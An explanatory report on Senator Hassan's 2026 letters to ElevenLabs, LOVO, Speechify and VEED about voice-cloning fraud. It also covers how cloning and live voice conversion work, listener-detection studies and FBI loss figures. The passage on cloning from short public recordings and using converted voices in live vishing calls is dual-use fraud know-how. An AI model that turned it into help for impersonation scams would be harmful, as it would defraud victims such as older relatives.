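# Senator Hassan's April 2026 letters to voice-cloning companies about AI fraud

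## What did Senator Hassan ask the voice-cloning companies?

On April 16, 2026, Maggie Hassan, a Democratic US senator from New Hampshire, wrote to four companies that sell AI voice tools: ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. She asked each company what it does to keep scammers from using its products, but did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing. These tools turn typed text into lifelike speech. People use them to narrate videos, podcasts and audiobooks or to listen to documents, and criminals use them to pose as a bank employee, a romantic partner or a relative in trouble. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* was the first press report of the letters, and the Joint Economic Committee (2026) has published all four letters in full.

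Hassan wrote as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, meaning the senior member of its minority party. She alone signed the letters, and she sent copies to the committee's Republican chairman, Representative David Schweikert, and its Republican vice chairman, Senator Eric Schmitt. Congress created the committee in the Employment Act of 1946, mainly to study the US economy continuously. It has ten members from each chamber, holds hearings and advises other members of Congress. Like every joint committee, it cannot send bills to the full House or Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History and Authority of the Joint Economic Committee* (2015).

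Hassan's office announced the letters in a Joint Economic Committee press release, *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), as part of a wider investigation of scams. According to the release, she pressed the companies to "increase efforts" against misuse. The letters are milder. Hassan writes that technology companies could do more, but she requests information and does not call on any of the four to change a product.

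Three different capabilities come up in the letters, and each suits a different kind of fraud.

- **Voice cloning** means making a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice from a recording of it. A scammer can use the copy to impersonate someone the victim knows.
- **A stock voice** is a ready-made AI voice that a user picks from a company's library. It is enough for a scammer who poses as a stranger, such as a bank clerk or a match on a dating app.
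- **Voice conversion** changes a live or recorded speaker's voice into another voice while keeping the words and timing. A caller can use it to hold a conversation in a voice other than their own.

### The four companies

ElevenLabs sells text-to-speech, voice cloning, dubbing and conversational voice agents to creators, software developers and large organizations. It is headquartered in the United States, according to the World Economic Forum's *ElevenLabs*, and Hassan wrote to its co-founder Mati Staniszewski at an address on Madison Avenue in New York. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company's annualized recurring revenue rose from $350 million at the start of 2026 to $500 million in early May. In September, ElevenLabs (2026) reported that it had 800 staff and that 55% of its revenue came from large organizations.

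At the time of the letters, LOVO, of Berkeley, California, sold an AI voice generator and an online video editor called Genny. Voice AI Space's directory entry, *LOVO*, lists its uses as advertising, training courses, podcasts and customer service lines. On May 27, 2026, less than six weeks after Hassan wrote, the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee liquidates the company, according to LOVO's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). It estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

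Speechify's main product is an app that reads documents, books and web pages aloud. Its founder, Cliff Weitzman, has dyslexia and first built it to get through his course readings at Brown University. Its users include people with dyslexia or poor eyesight. The company also sells voice generation, dubbing and cloning, and developers can add its voices to their own software through an API. PromptLoop's *What Does Speechify Do?*, another directory entry, lists Speechify's headquarters as remote, but Hassan addressed her letter to the company in St. Petersburg, Florida.

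VEED, based in Shoreditch, London, sells people and businesses online software for editing web videos, with features that include AI voiceovers and voice cloning. Of the four companies, it is the only one Hassan wrote to at an address outside the United States.

### The ten requests

Each letter is eight pages long. Hassan uses the first five to explain why she is writing, citing fraud cases, loss estimates, and investigations of the industry's safeguards by Consumer Reports and the news outlet Proof. She then makes ten numbered requests, most with several parts.

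**Monitoring and bans (requests 1 and 2).** Hassan asks whether the company monitors user activity, or the audio users create, for breaches of its rules against fraud. She asks whether it detects, flags or blocks phrases common in scams, how often it checks that blocking certain terms works, and how often it updates the list. She also asks whether it detects users who create a voice to impersonate an official of a bank, government office or other organization. In request 2, she asks, if the company bans offenders, in what circumstances it has done so, how many users it has banned for scams, and how it stops them from coming back. She also asks when, if ever, it reports them to law enforcement.

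Requests 3 and 4 ask what consent checks the company has, meaning technical steps meant to show that the person whose voice a user wants to clone has agreed, such as having that person read a set script aloud. Hassan names two possible conditions. The user could be required to make the clone from audio recorded in real time, or to upload authentic audio of the speaker that is not public, perhaps of a certain length or read from a unique script. Both conditions would hinder a scammer who has only a clip from social media, because the clip is public and the speaker is not there to read anything. Hassan also asks how the company knows that a recording submitted for verification is authentic, since a fake voice could read the script too.

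In request 4, Hassan asks whether the company tracks attempts to clone a voice without consent and, if so, how many attempts and separate users it has detected. She also asks how many of these cases it detected before the clone was created and how many only afterwards. By the time a company detects an existing clone, a scammer may already have used it in a call.

**Public figures and minors (requests 5 and 6).** Hassan asks what the company does to prevent unauthorized clones of celebrities and politicians. She asks how many attempts it has detected, how many it stopped in real time, and how many users succeeded. For the successes, she asks whether the company works out how the user got past its defenses and what it changes as a result. She also asks the company to estimate, as a percentage, how often its real-time defenses work. The word "unauthorized" matters because some companies openly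 offer celebrity voices. Speechify (2026), for example, advertises AI voices of Snoop Dogg, Gwyneth Paltrow and MrBeast. On minors, she asks how the company keeps both clones of real children's voices and synthetic child voices from harmful or exploitative use.

**Detection and watermarks (requests 7 and 8).** These requests concern audio that has already left the platform. Hassan asks whether the company has a tool that can recognize audio made with its own products, and whether the public can use it. She asks separately about watermarks, which are hidden signals in generated audio that software can detect, and about any other sign that a recording came from AI. She also asks who can read these marks and whether the police get more information than the public does.

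In request 9, Hassan asks whether the company requires users to explain why they want to clone a voice and, if not, why not.

**Contractual liability (request 10).** Her last question is whether the company's contracts with customers settle who is liable if someone misuses the product.

Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* presents the letters as mainly about enforcement. Hassan wants to know whether the companies enforce their rules as well as whether they have them. This is clearest in requests 2, 4 and 5, the only ones in which she asks for counts of offenders or offenses, or for a success rate. In request 1 she asks how often the company does certain things. A company could answer the other six by describing its policies and products.

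Most of the requests for figures depend on an earlier answer, so a company that says it does not track attempts has no numbers to give. Hassan names no period for the counts and does not define an attempt, so the four companies' answers might be hard to compare. The success rate is even harder to compare because a company cannot count clones it has not detected. For example, a company that blocked 900 attempts to clone public figures and later found 100 clones that had slipped through could report a success rate of 90%. If another 200 clones had gone undetected, the true rate would be 75%.

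Hassan's requests also leave out some subjects that she raises earlier in the letters. She reports Consumer Reports' finding that most of the companies it studied did little to learn who their customers were, and its view that they should do so "at a bare minimum", but she does not ask the four companies whether they verify their customers' identities. Her closest question is about keeping banned users out. She also describes real-time voice conversion as an advance that helps phone scammers, but none of the ten requests deals with it specifically.

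### How the letters differ

The four letters share most of their text. Where they differ, Hassan seems to have tailored the wording to each company's products and published rules.

| | ElevenLabs | LOVO | Speechify | VEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice library, as Hassan describes it | Thousands of voices, dozens of languages | More than 500 voices, 100 languages | More than 1,000 voices, over 60 languages | More than 35 voices, dozens of languages |
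| Flirtatious or intimate voices | Named voices from the library | "Flirty" and "intimate" speaker options | Blog post on describing voices | No mention |
| Company rule at issue in request 1 | Ban on scams and fraud | Ban on unlawful activity | Ban on fraudulent activity | Ban on fraudulent activity |
| Extra question: does monitoring look for scams specifically? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request 5 | "No-go voices" and other well-known people | Public figures | Public figures | Public figures |
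| Request 6 | How does it enforce its ban on cloning minors? | Does it allow cloning of minors? | Does it allow cloning of minors? | Does it allow cloning of minors? |

The ElevenLabs letter mentions "no-go voices", the company's term for public figures' voices that its system is meant to refuse to clone. The list covers hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities, according to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*. Hassan asks the other three companies nearly the same questions about public figures. However, she can ask ElevenLabs how often its advertised safeguard fails, while she first has to ask the others whether they watch for such cloning at all. Her questions about minors differ in the same way, because ElevenLabs' terms already forbid cloning a child's voice.

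Hassan discusses flirtatious voices as part of her argument about romance scams, in which a criminal feigns love to get money. ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", and she quotes its descriptions of two of them, the "sophisticated charmer" and the "velvet rogue". She notes that LOVO's speaker options include "flirty" and "intimate". Her evidence on Speechify is weaker. She cites a 2023 post on the company's blog about how to describe a voice, which remarks on the intimacy of breathy and throaty voices. She does not cite a case in which a scammer used any of these voices, and tells LOVO and Speechify only that romance scammers "could potentially misuse" such characteristics. She does not return to the subject in her ten requests.

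The library figures go out of date quickly. SiliconANGLE counted more than 10,000 voices at ElevenLabs within three weeks of the letter, and by November 2026 the company's home page, *Free AI Voice Generator & Voice Agents Platform*, advertised more than 17,500. Library size is also a poor guide to the risk of impersonation, because a user who can clone a voice does not need to find it in a library. VEED, for example, has the smallest library of the four but also offers cloning.

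Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the study Hassan cites most on consent, covered ElevenLabs, LOVO and Speechify but not VEED.

### First reactions

None of the letters sets a deadline. Hassan writes only that she seeks responses to her requests.

An ElevenLabs spokesperson told Axios that the company has "a comprehensive set of safeguards to ...". The spokesperson said it blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures and uses automated and human review to find violations. LOVO, Speechify and VEED did not immediately respond to Axios.

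Axios also reported that the companies were not accused of wrongdoing. This is true of the letters, in which Hassan describes several frauds but does not link any of them to the four companies' products. LOVO was, however, already defending a separate civil suit, in which two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, allege that it trained its system on their voices without proper permission. Bloomberg Law reported that the judge paused the case after the bankruptcy filing.

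The ElevenLabs statement touches on requests 1 and 5 in general terms. In November 2026, the company's *Safety* web page covered several more of Hassan's subjects. The company says there that it bans persistent or serious violators, refers criminal activity to law enforcement and offers the public a tool for recognizing audio made with ElevenLabs. It also concedes that its safeguards will sometimes miss malicious users. Neither the statement nor the page includes how many users it has banned, how many clones it has blocked or how many got through.

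## How is a voice cloned, and can listeners tell?

In her letters for the Joint Economic Committee, Hassan writes that AI tools can clone a real person's voice "from a brief audio sample" and cites research finding that people are bad at recognizing clones. The evidence supports both claims, at least for voices the listener does not know. Far fewer studies cover the situation in a grandparent scam, in which a criminal phones someone and poses as a relative in trouble or as that relative's lawyer.

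### From a recording to new speech

Suppose a user uploads a ten-second recording of a friend and types a sentence the friend has never said. A typical text-to-speech system then works in three steps.

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the recording into a list of numbers that describes the friend's voice. The list captures qualities such as pitch and tone but not the words.
2. A second network takes the typed sentence and the description and predicts a series of sound units, each of which stands for a tiny slice of audio. This step determines how the friend will seem to pronounce each word, how long each sound lasts and where the pitch rises.
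3. A decoder, or vocoder, turns the units into a waveform, the tens of thousands of numbers per second that a loudspeaker needs to produce sound.

Systems differ mostly in the second step. Many older ones predict a spectrogram, which is a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. Many newer ones represent speech as a sequence of short codes and predict one code after another, as a language model predicts words. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes this as the dominant design among freely available models. ElevenLabs and other commercial providers use proprietary systems, which may combine the steps differently.

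The description of a voice can be short. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used 192 numbers per voice to find pairs of people who sound alike. Software can compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores for voices that are more alike. It is not a percentage of likeness or the chance that a listener will confuse two voices. The pairs that Barrington and colleagues chose had an average score of 0.6, but the typical listener judged only 11% of them to be the same person.

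A voice-cloning model can work from a short recording because its developers have already trained it on many other people's speech. The model uses the recording as a guide to the voice, but the recording does not change the model. If the speaker never asks a question in the recording, the model relies on how other people ask questions. The clone may lose some of the speaker's individuality as a result. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, a study of how people judge clones of themselves and their friends, notes that such models tend to even out accents and speaking styles.

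The slower method trains an existing model further on a longer recording of one person. This takes more computing time, but it changes the model, which can then pick up more of that person's habits of speech.

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. The software separates a speaker's words and intonation from the sound of their voice, then rebuilds the speech in the target's voice. The hesitations and emotion therefore come from a live person, who can also answer questions. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, a study by Alobera, López and Lasa for the cybersecurity company NCC Group, explains that a phone scammer who relies on text-to-speech has to prepare sentences in advance or type each reply, which causes an unnatural delay. Voice agents avoid the typing because a language model writes the replies, but the criminal gives up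 direct control of the conversation.

### Are three seconds enough?

The common claim that three seconds of audio are enough for an 85% match comes from *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), a report by McAfee, which sells security software. McAfee's researchers used a free tool to clone a colleague's voice from three to four seconds of audio. They estimated the 85% match themselves, on a scale that counted 85% likeness or more as high. The report does not describe any test with outside listeners, so the figure, which comes from a single voice, does not measure how many people the clone would fool. The researchers got better results with more recordings and found that people with an unusual pace, rhythm or style of speech were harder to clone.

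Most of this detail was lost as the claim spread. McAfee's own press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, shortened three to four seconds to "just three seconds". Axios' *Generative AI is making voice scams easier to believe* (2023) said three seconds of audio was enough to make a clone that criminals could use in a scam call. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), a research paper, presents the 85% match as the result of an experiment, and Entrepreneur called the match "85% accuracy".

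Trend Micro, another security company, reports in *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) that its researchers have confirmed McAfee's three-second figure. But researchers who tested clones on listeners mostly used longer samples. Barrington and colleagues came closest to three seconds, making each clone from two recorded responses. Clips in their study averaged 5.4 seconds, so two might total about 11 seconds. The Acoustical Society of America's *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?* describes clones made from about a minute of speech. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used around four minutes in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) collected at least an hour for each of four newsreaders in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*.

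| Source | Audio per cloned voice | Who judged the clones |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 3 to 4 seconds | McAfee's own researchers |
| Barrington and colleagues | Two short recordings | 604 listeners |
| Acoustical Society of America | About 1 minute | More than 60 listeners |
| Lavan and colleagues | About 4 minutes | 100 listeners, in two experiments |
| Alobera and colleagues | As little as 5 minutes | Staff at client companies |
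| Gohsen and colleagues | At least 1 hour | 30 listeners |

None of these teams compared different sample lengths under otherwise equal conditions, so their results do not establish a minimum length. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, estimates that a few seconds of audio are enough to produce a recognizably similar voice, but that a clone needs ten to sixty seconds of clean speech to stay convincing through a whole phone call. That estimate is reasonable given the evidence, but nobody has measured the threshold.

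Product recommendations are also a poor guide to how much audio a scammer needs. Gohsen and colleagues reported in January 2026 that ElevenLabs suggests at least 30 minutes. That advice probably applies to training a model on one person, because Barrington's and Lavan's teams both used the company's Instant Voice Cloning with far less. Companies also recommend lengths that help customers get good quality, and a scammer may not need the same quality. As McAfee points out, a frightened parent may act on a voice that is only roughly right.

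Three seconds of audio may therefore be enough for a rough likeness, but McAfee's test does not show that it is enough to fool a relative. Whether a scammer needs three seconds or a minute hardly matters for someone who has posted videos online, since a scammer can easily find a minute of their speech. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, cloned its president's voice from about ten minutes of public video with mediocre sound, according to Notebookcheck.

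### What happens when people listen for fakes

Barrington and colleagues ran two main experiments with clones of 220 US speakers. In the first, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices might be AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. Their answers for pairs of similar-sounding strangers show that they were not simply giving that answer every time.

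In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Clones passed for the right person about 80% of the time when nobody had mentioned AI, but only about 40% passed as real when people were listening for fakes.

Hassan quotes the paper as finding that AI-generated voices "will soon be indistinguishable from real ones". This was a prediction, which the researchers introduced with "there is good reason to believe".

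Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted clips and 56.7% for scripted ones, although the researchers could not fully separate the effect of speaking style from that of clip length. They suggest that people who suspect a fake keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. This may help less against voice conversion, because a live person supplies the spontaneous speech.

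Lavan and colleagues found clones even harder to spot. Fifty UK listeners judged 40 real voices and 40 clones, and labeled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clones may have been better because they were made from longer samples, but the researchers also made the task harder by removing breaths and background noise from all the clips and replacing clones that had obvious glitches. A scammer can likewise discard bad takes when preparing a voicemail, but not during a live call.

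The same team also tested generic voices, which ElevenLabs had generated to fit a gender, age and accent without copying anyone. Listeners were much better at recognizing these as AI-generated. They labeled only 41% as human, compared with 81% of the real recordings in that experiment. In a further experiment that mixed all three kinds of voice, listeners labeled 39% of the generic voices, 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices as human.

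*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with stock voices reading the openings of scam calls. The 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. The researchers wrote "uh", "um" and short pauses into the scripts for both the AI voices and the human speakers, and many listeners treated such details as signs of a human. But the experiment used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than stock voices in general.

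The largest of these studies, by Müller and Choong, was an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about real speech and the output of 138 systems. Players recognized 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. They caught 76.8% of the fakes from one family of models but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which is very close to the figure Barrington and colleagues found for ElevenLabs clones. A software detector scored 94.5% overall.

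Players recognized 64.1% of real clips as real, down from 72.7% in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. The two games used different real recordings, which could explain part of the drop, but Lavan's team saw a similar effect with identical ones. Their listeners labeled 81% of the real voices as human when these were mixed with generic AI voices, but only 62% when they were mixed with clones. A person who expects fakes may hang up on a relative who really is in trouble.

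Practice makes listeners slightly better at spotting fake speech, at best. Players in Müller and Choong's game learned the right answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15 rounds. Some of that gain may come from weaker players quitting. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

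### Familiar voices and telephone calls

A grandparent knows the grandchild's voice, while the listeners in the larger experiments mostly heard strangers. Familiarity could help the grandparent detect a clone, because they have years of memories to compare it with, but they could also stop checking once they recognize the voice.

Evidence on whether listeners can tell is mixed. In one of 12 listening studies reviewed by Gohsen and colleagues, participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and identified it correctly in only 37% of cases. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 Mandarin-speaking listeners on converted voices of acquaintances and strangers. They matched a converted voice to the right speaker about 85% of the time. Knowing the speaker made no significant difference, but a study this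 small could easily have missed a modest effect.

Some evidence suggests that people hear something wrong in clones of voices they know well. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings or about equally trustworthy, while strangers tended to find the same clones more trustworthy than the recordings. But the participants were rating personality, and a person can find a voice slightly less trustworthy without suspecting that it is fake.

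A phone line also carries a narrower range of frequencies than the web audio in most of these experiments, which could hide both a clone's flaws and the details by which people recognize a relative. *RVCBench* (2026), a set of tests for cloning models, includes simulated telephone audio, but it computes sound quality and doesn't test whether people believe the voice. Clones may also be easier to understand than human voices on a bad line. In an experiment that PsyPost describes, listeners understood 67.5% of the words cloned voices spoke against background noise, compared with 54.1% for human voices.

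*It Really Worked!*, a study of simulated scam calls, comes closest to the conditions of a real scam. Its 14 participants were seven pairs of relatives or friends, and the calls combined a cloned familiar voice with a trusted caller ID. A study this small can show how people react to such a call, but not how often the scam succeeds.

Victims are also frightened and in a hurry. Barrington and colleagues expect people outside the laboratory to pay less attention to the voice and so be easier to fool. Gohsen and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving 30 listeners a light memory task while they judged newsreaders' voices. The task did not generally make them worse at spotting clones. But it was far milder than believing that a grandchild is in jail, so the effect of panic remains untested.

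### Cloning in a live conversation

Hassan relies on the NCC Group study when she claims that criminals can now convert their voices during a call. In that study, Alobera and colleagues reported in September 2025 that they had cloned voices from minutes of public recordings, with a few hours of training, and used the clones in live phone calls. They give no total price but write that many individuals could afford the equipment, and a laptop was enough for a working demonstration.

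Delay had been one of the main obstacles to such calls. The researchers set out to convert speech quickly enough to avoid suspicion and say they succeeded. They do not report the length of the delay, so other researchers cannot compare it with the pauses in an ordinary phone call.

NCC Group then used the method in security tests for its clients. The callers obtained confidential information and persuaded staff to reset passwords and change email addresses. This is stronger evidence of danger than a listening test, because the targets were doing their normal jobs and took real actions. But Alobera and colleagues do not report how many calls they made or what share succeeded, and NCC Group sells such tests. The callers had other advantages, including a specialist in deception, prepared cover stories and a faked caller ID. Without comparison calls in an ordinary voice, readers cannot tell how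 much the cloned voice helped.

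## How much fraud uses cloned voices?

Nobody has a reliable figure. In 2025, people who filed complaints with the FBI that mentioned AI reported losing $893 million, but most of that money went into fake investments, and the FBI does not publish a total for voice cloning. The only amount it connects directly with cloned voices is about $5 million, which victims lost to callers posing as a loved one in distress. Surveys suggest that most fraud is never reported to the FBI, but in several of the cases Hassan cites, the evidence that a voice was cloned is weak.

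### How the FBI counts a complaint

The $893 million comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). IC3, the Internet Crime Complaint Center, collects victims' reports and publishes yearly totals. It gives each complaint a single crime type, such as investment fraud or extortion, and can add labels called descriptors. The descriptor "AI Related" applies when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)".

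A complaint can count as AI-related because the victim writes that the caller's voice must have been AI-generated. Read literally, the definition also covers someone who put their savings into a fake AI trading program, even if the criminals used no AI. IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and may set the crime type or adjust the loss, but the FBI does not describe any check on whether the criminals used AI.

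IC3 labeled 22,364 complaints as AI-related in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. The average loss was therefore:

$893,346,472 / 22,364 = about $39,900 per complaint

The average loss in AI-related complaints is nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints, but investment fraud explains most of the difference. AI-related investment complaints averaged about $145,000 in losses. The other AI-related complaints averaged about $14,500, not much more than the $13,100 average for all non-investment complaints.

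IC3 recorded $17.7 billion in losses to all cyber-enabled fraud, the "nearly $18 billion" in ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026). AI's share was:

$893 million / $17,697 million = 5.0%

The exact share is slightly lower, because the AI-related total includes some cyberattacks that IC3 does not classify as fraud. AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints to IC3.

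People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so AI-related crime does not seem to affect older people much more than other cybercrime does. IC3's tables for older victims show that it did not record the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to report yet.

### What the breakdown shows about voice

IC3 has no crime type or descriptor for voice cloning, but the FBI explains how criminals could use AI in four kinds of fraud. It mentions voice in all four, alongside chatbots, fake profiles and videos. In the table, business email compromise means fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to make a company send money.

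| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that crime | Use of voice that the FBI describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% | Fake celebrities and executives promoting investments |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% | Cloned voice asking for a wire payment |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% | None |
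| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% | Cloned voice of a loved one in distress |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% | Fake voices of applicants in online job interviews |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% | None |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% | None |

Grandparent scams fall under "confidence and romance", where the FBI reports losses of over $5 million to "distress" scams, or 0.6% of the AI-related total. The FBI does not make clear whether this figure covers only calls in which the victim mentioned AI. The figure may also miss similar crimes. For example, if a caller pretends to have kidnapped someone's daughter, IC3 might file the complaint under extortion because the caller made a threat.

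AI-related complaints about business email compromise, tech support, romance, government impersonation and extortion account for $79 million in losses, or 9% of the $893 million AI-related total. That is the most that voice cloning could account for in those categories. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the total. The FBI writes that investment scammers often use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, and that fake investment clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of trusted figures. It does not estimate how many victims heard such a voice, so nobody can work out voice cloning's share of the total.

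The breakdown also does not account for 8,868 AI-related complaints and $95 million in losses. IC3 adds descriptors only after someone has selected a crime type, so every AI-related complaint should appear under one, but the crime types in the national table add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. IC3's figures for Alabama include a category called "No Lead Value" that the national table lacks. This category may explain some of the missing complaints, but it had no losses in Alabama, so it probably does not explain the missing money.

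Hassan is also concerned about flirtatious voices. Her Joint Economic Committee letters cite Federal Trade Commission (FTC) data showing that romance scams cost victims more than $1 billion in a year, but that total includes scams that didn't use AI. In IC3's data, AI-related complaints account for about 2% of losses to confidence and romance fraud. Hassan also quotes an FBI agent who investigates romance scams and has seen criminals offer to talk by phone, using AI to disguise their voices. The agent's account is good evidence that this happens, but it doesn't show how often.

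### Why the true figure could be higher

Most scam victims never tell the federal government. Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults for *United States of Scams* (2026) and found that victims had reported only 13% of the scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Many of those who did not report a scam to anyone thought reporting would not help them get their money back, or did not know where to go. Victims were more likely to report large losses, but they still reported only 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more to these agencies.

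Gallup also asked whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and 12% of respondents said yes, more than five times AI's share of IC3 complaints. One likely reason is that Gallup asked everyone who described a scam, while IC3 counts AI only when it comes up in the complaint. IC3 also takes complaints about hacking, harassment and other crimes that Gallup left out.

The 12% covers fake videos, images and text as well as voices, so it too is broader than voice cloning. It rests on roughly 60 people's accounts of scams against themselves or someone in their household. AI's share of the money lost could differ from its 12% share of scams, because a few very large losses make up much of the total. The median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. Taking 12% of Gallup's estimate of $68 billion in total losses, which gives about $8 billion, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate losses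 to AI scams.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, did produce a dollar estimate for AI. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), it put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The method is simple. The group takes losses reported to IC3 and multiplies them by 7.1 to allow for unreported crime, a factor that the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* calls the most accurate available:

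$893 million × 7.1 = $6.3 billion

This assumes that victims of AI-related fraud are as likely to report it as victims of other cybercrime. If they report more often, perhaps because their average loss is larger, the estimate is too high. The group also writes that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion to its $148.2 billion total. But the $148.2 billion is 7.1 times all the losses reported to IC3, including AI-related ones, so it already includes the $6.3 billion.

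Some victims also never learn that AI was involved. The FBI notes that investment fraud cost more than $8 billion, of which AI-related complaints account for only $632 million. It concludes that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. The gap does not prove this, because it could also exist if most investment scammers used no AI. But the conclusion is reasonable, because listeners often mistake AI voices for human ones.

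Victims probably overlook stock voices more often than clones. When a criminal uses a stock voice to pose as a bank's fraud department, the victim has no real employee to compare it with and may never think about it again. In a grandparent scam, the victim usually discovers the fraud by reaching the real grandchild, and then knows that the voice was false but not how the criminal produced it.

### Why it could be lower

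Criminals ran grandparent scams long before they could clone voices. A caller would sob, say little and let the frightened grandparent supply a name. A victim of this trick today may well conclude that the voice was cloned, especially after reading about AI scams, and IC3 counts a complaint that mentions this suspicion as AI-related. A few seconds of crying over the phone may not include enough normal speech for a relative to tell a clone from an actor.

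Criminals also have little need for a clone in many common scams. In victims' accounts to Gallup, scammers most often posed as tech support workers, bank employees, government or police officials, and financial advisers. Victims don't normally know the people in these roles, so a scammer can use a stock voice or their own. Phone calls played a part in 45% of the scams, and some of the others may have involved no spoken contact. Cloning a relative's voice takes extra work, because the criminal has to find a recording and connect the speaker to the person being called.

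Better official figures may not come soon. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended developing a government-wide estimate of scams and a definition of them. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

### The cases in Hassan's letters

Hassan mentions two sets of scam calls in New Hampshire and two older thefts from businesses. The evidence that criminals used AI comes from different people in each case, and her wording is sometimes more certain than that of the news reports she cites.

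A New York man went to prison for his part in a grandparent scam that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Hassan's evidence that the scam used AI comes from the victims, and she mentions no recording of the calls, cloning software or expert analysis. In the passage she quotes, the New Hampshire Union Leader wrote that "victims say" the scam involved AI that mimicked a loved one's voice. One parent remembered hearing "my son's voice full of terror". Hassan says this parent was describing "the deepfake call", which presents the victims' belief as fact. The prison sentence does not settle whether AI was used, because a court can convict someone of such a theft without deciding how an accomplice made the voice. Hassan also dates the sentencing to June 2025, but the news report she cites, with a headline about the man getting four to eight years, appeared on September 24.

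**The Merrimack County calls.** In 2024, police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, investigated dozens of reports of scam calls. At least two residents fell for them, and one paid $5,000. The claim that the callers used AI comes from the police, as the local television station WMUR made clear in its headline, and Hassan is appropriately cautious in writing that criminals "allegedly" used it. The callers posed as police officers as well as relatives. A caller doesn't need a cloned voice to pose as an officer unless the victim knows that officer, so the calls may not all have used the same technique, even if the police were right about AI.

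Hassan writes that a bank manager in Hong Kong authorized $35 million in transfers in 2020 after a cloned voice impersonated a client. She cites a 2021 Forbes article. In its headline, Forbes attributed the finding that the voice was cloned to police and described the voice as a company director's. A police finding is stronger evidence than a victim's impression, but Hassan neither mentions the police nor says how they reached their finding.

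In 2019, a manager at a British energy firm wired more than $240,000 abroad on what he took to be his boss's instructions. The Washington Post's headline described voice-mimicking software as "reportedly used in a major theft". Hassan left out that qualification and described the caller as "a deepfake clone of his boss's voice".

Hassan also writes that cloned voices can get past banks' voice identification. One of her sources is a 2023 Vice article in which a reporter described breaking into a bank account with an AI-generated voice. The demonstration is useful evidence of a weakness, but it was not a case of fraud.

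A larger business case involved faked video as well as sound. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. It cites the Hong Kong police for the loss. The loss equals 85% of all losses from AI-related business email compromise that victims reported to IC3 in 2025, so a few such cases could make the total vary widely from year to year.

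### Deborah Del Mastro's account

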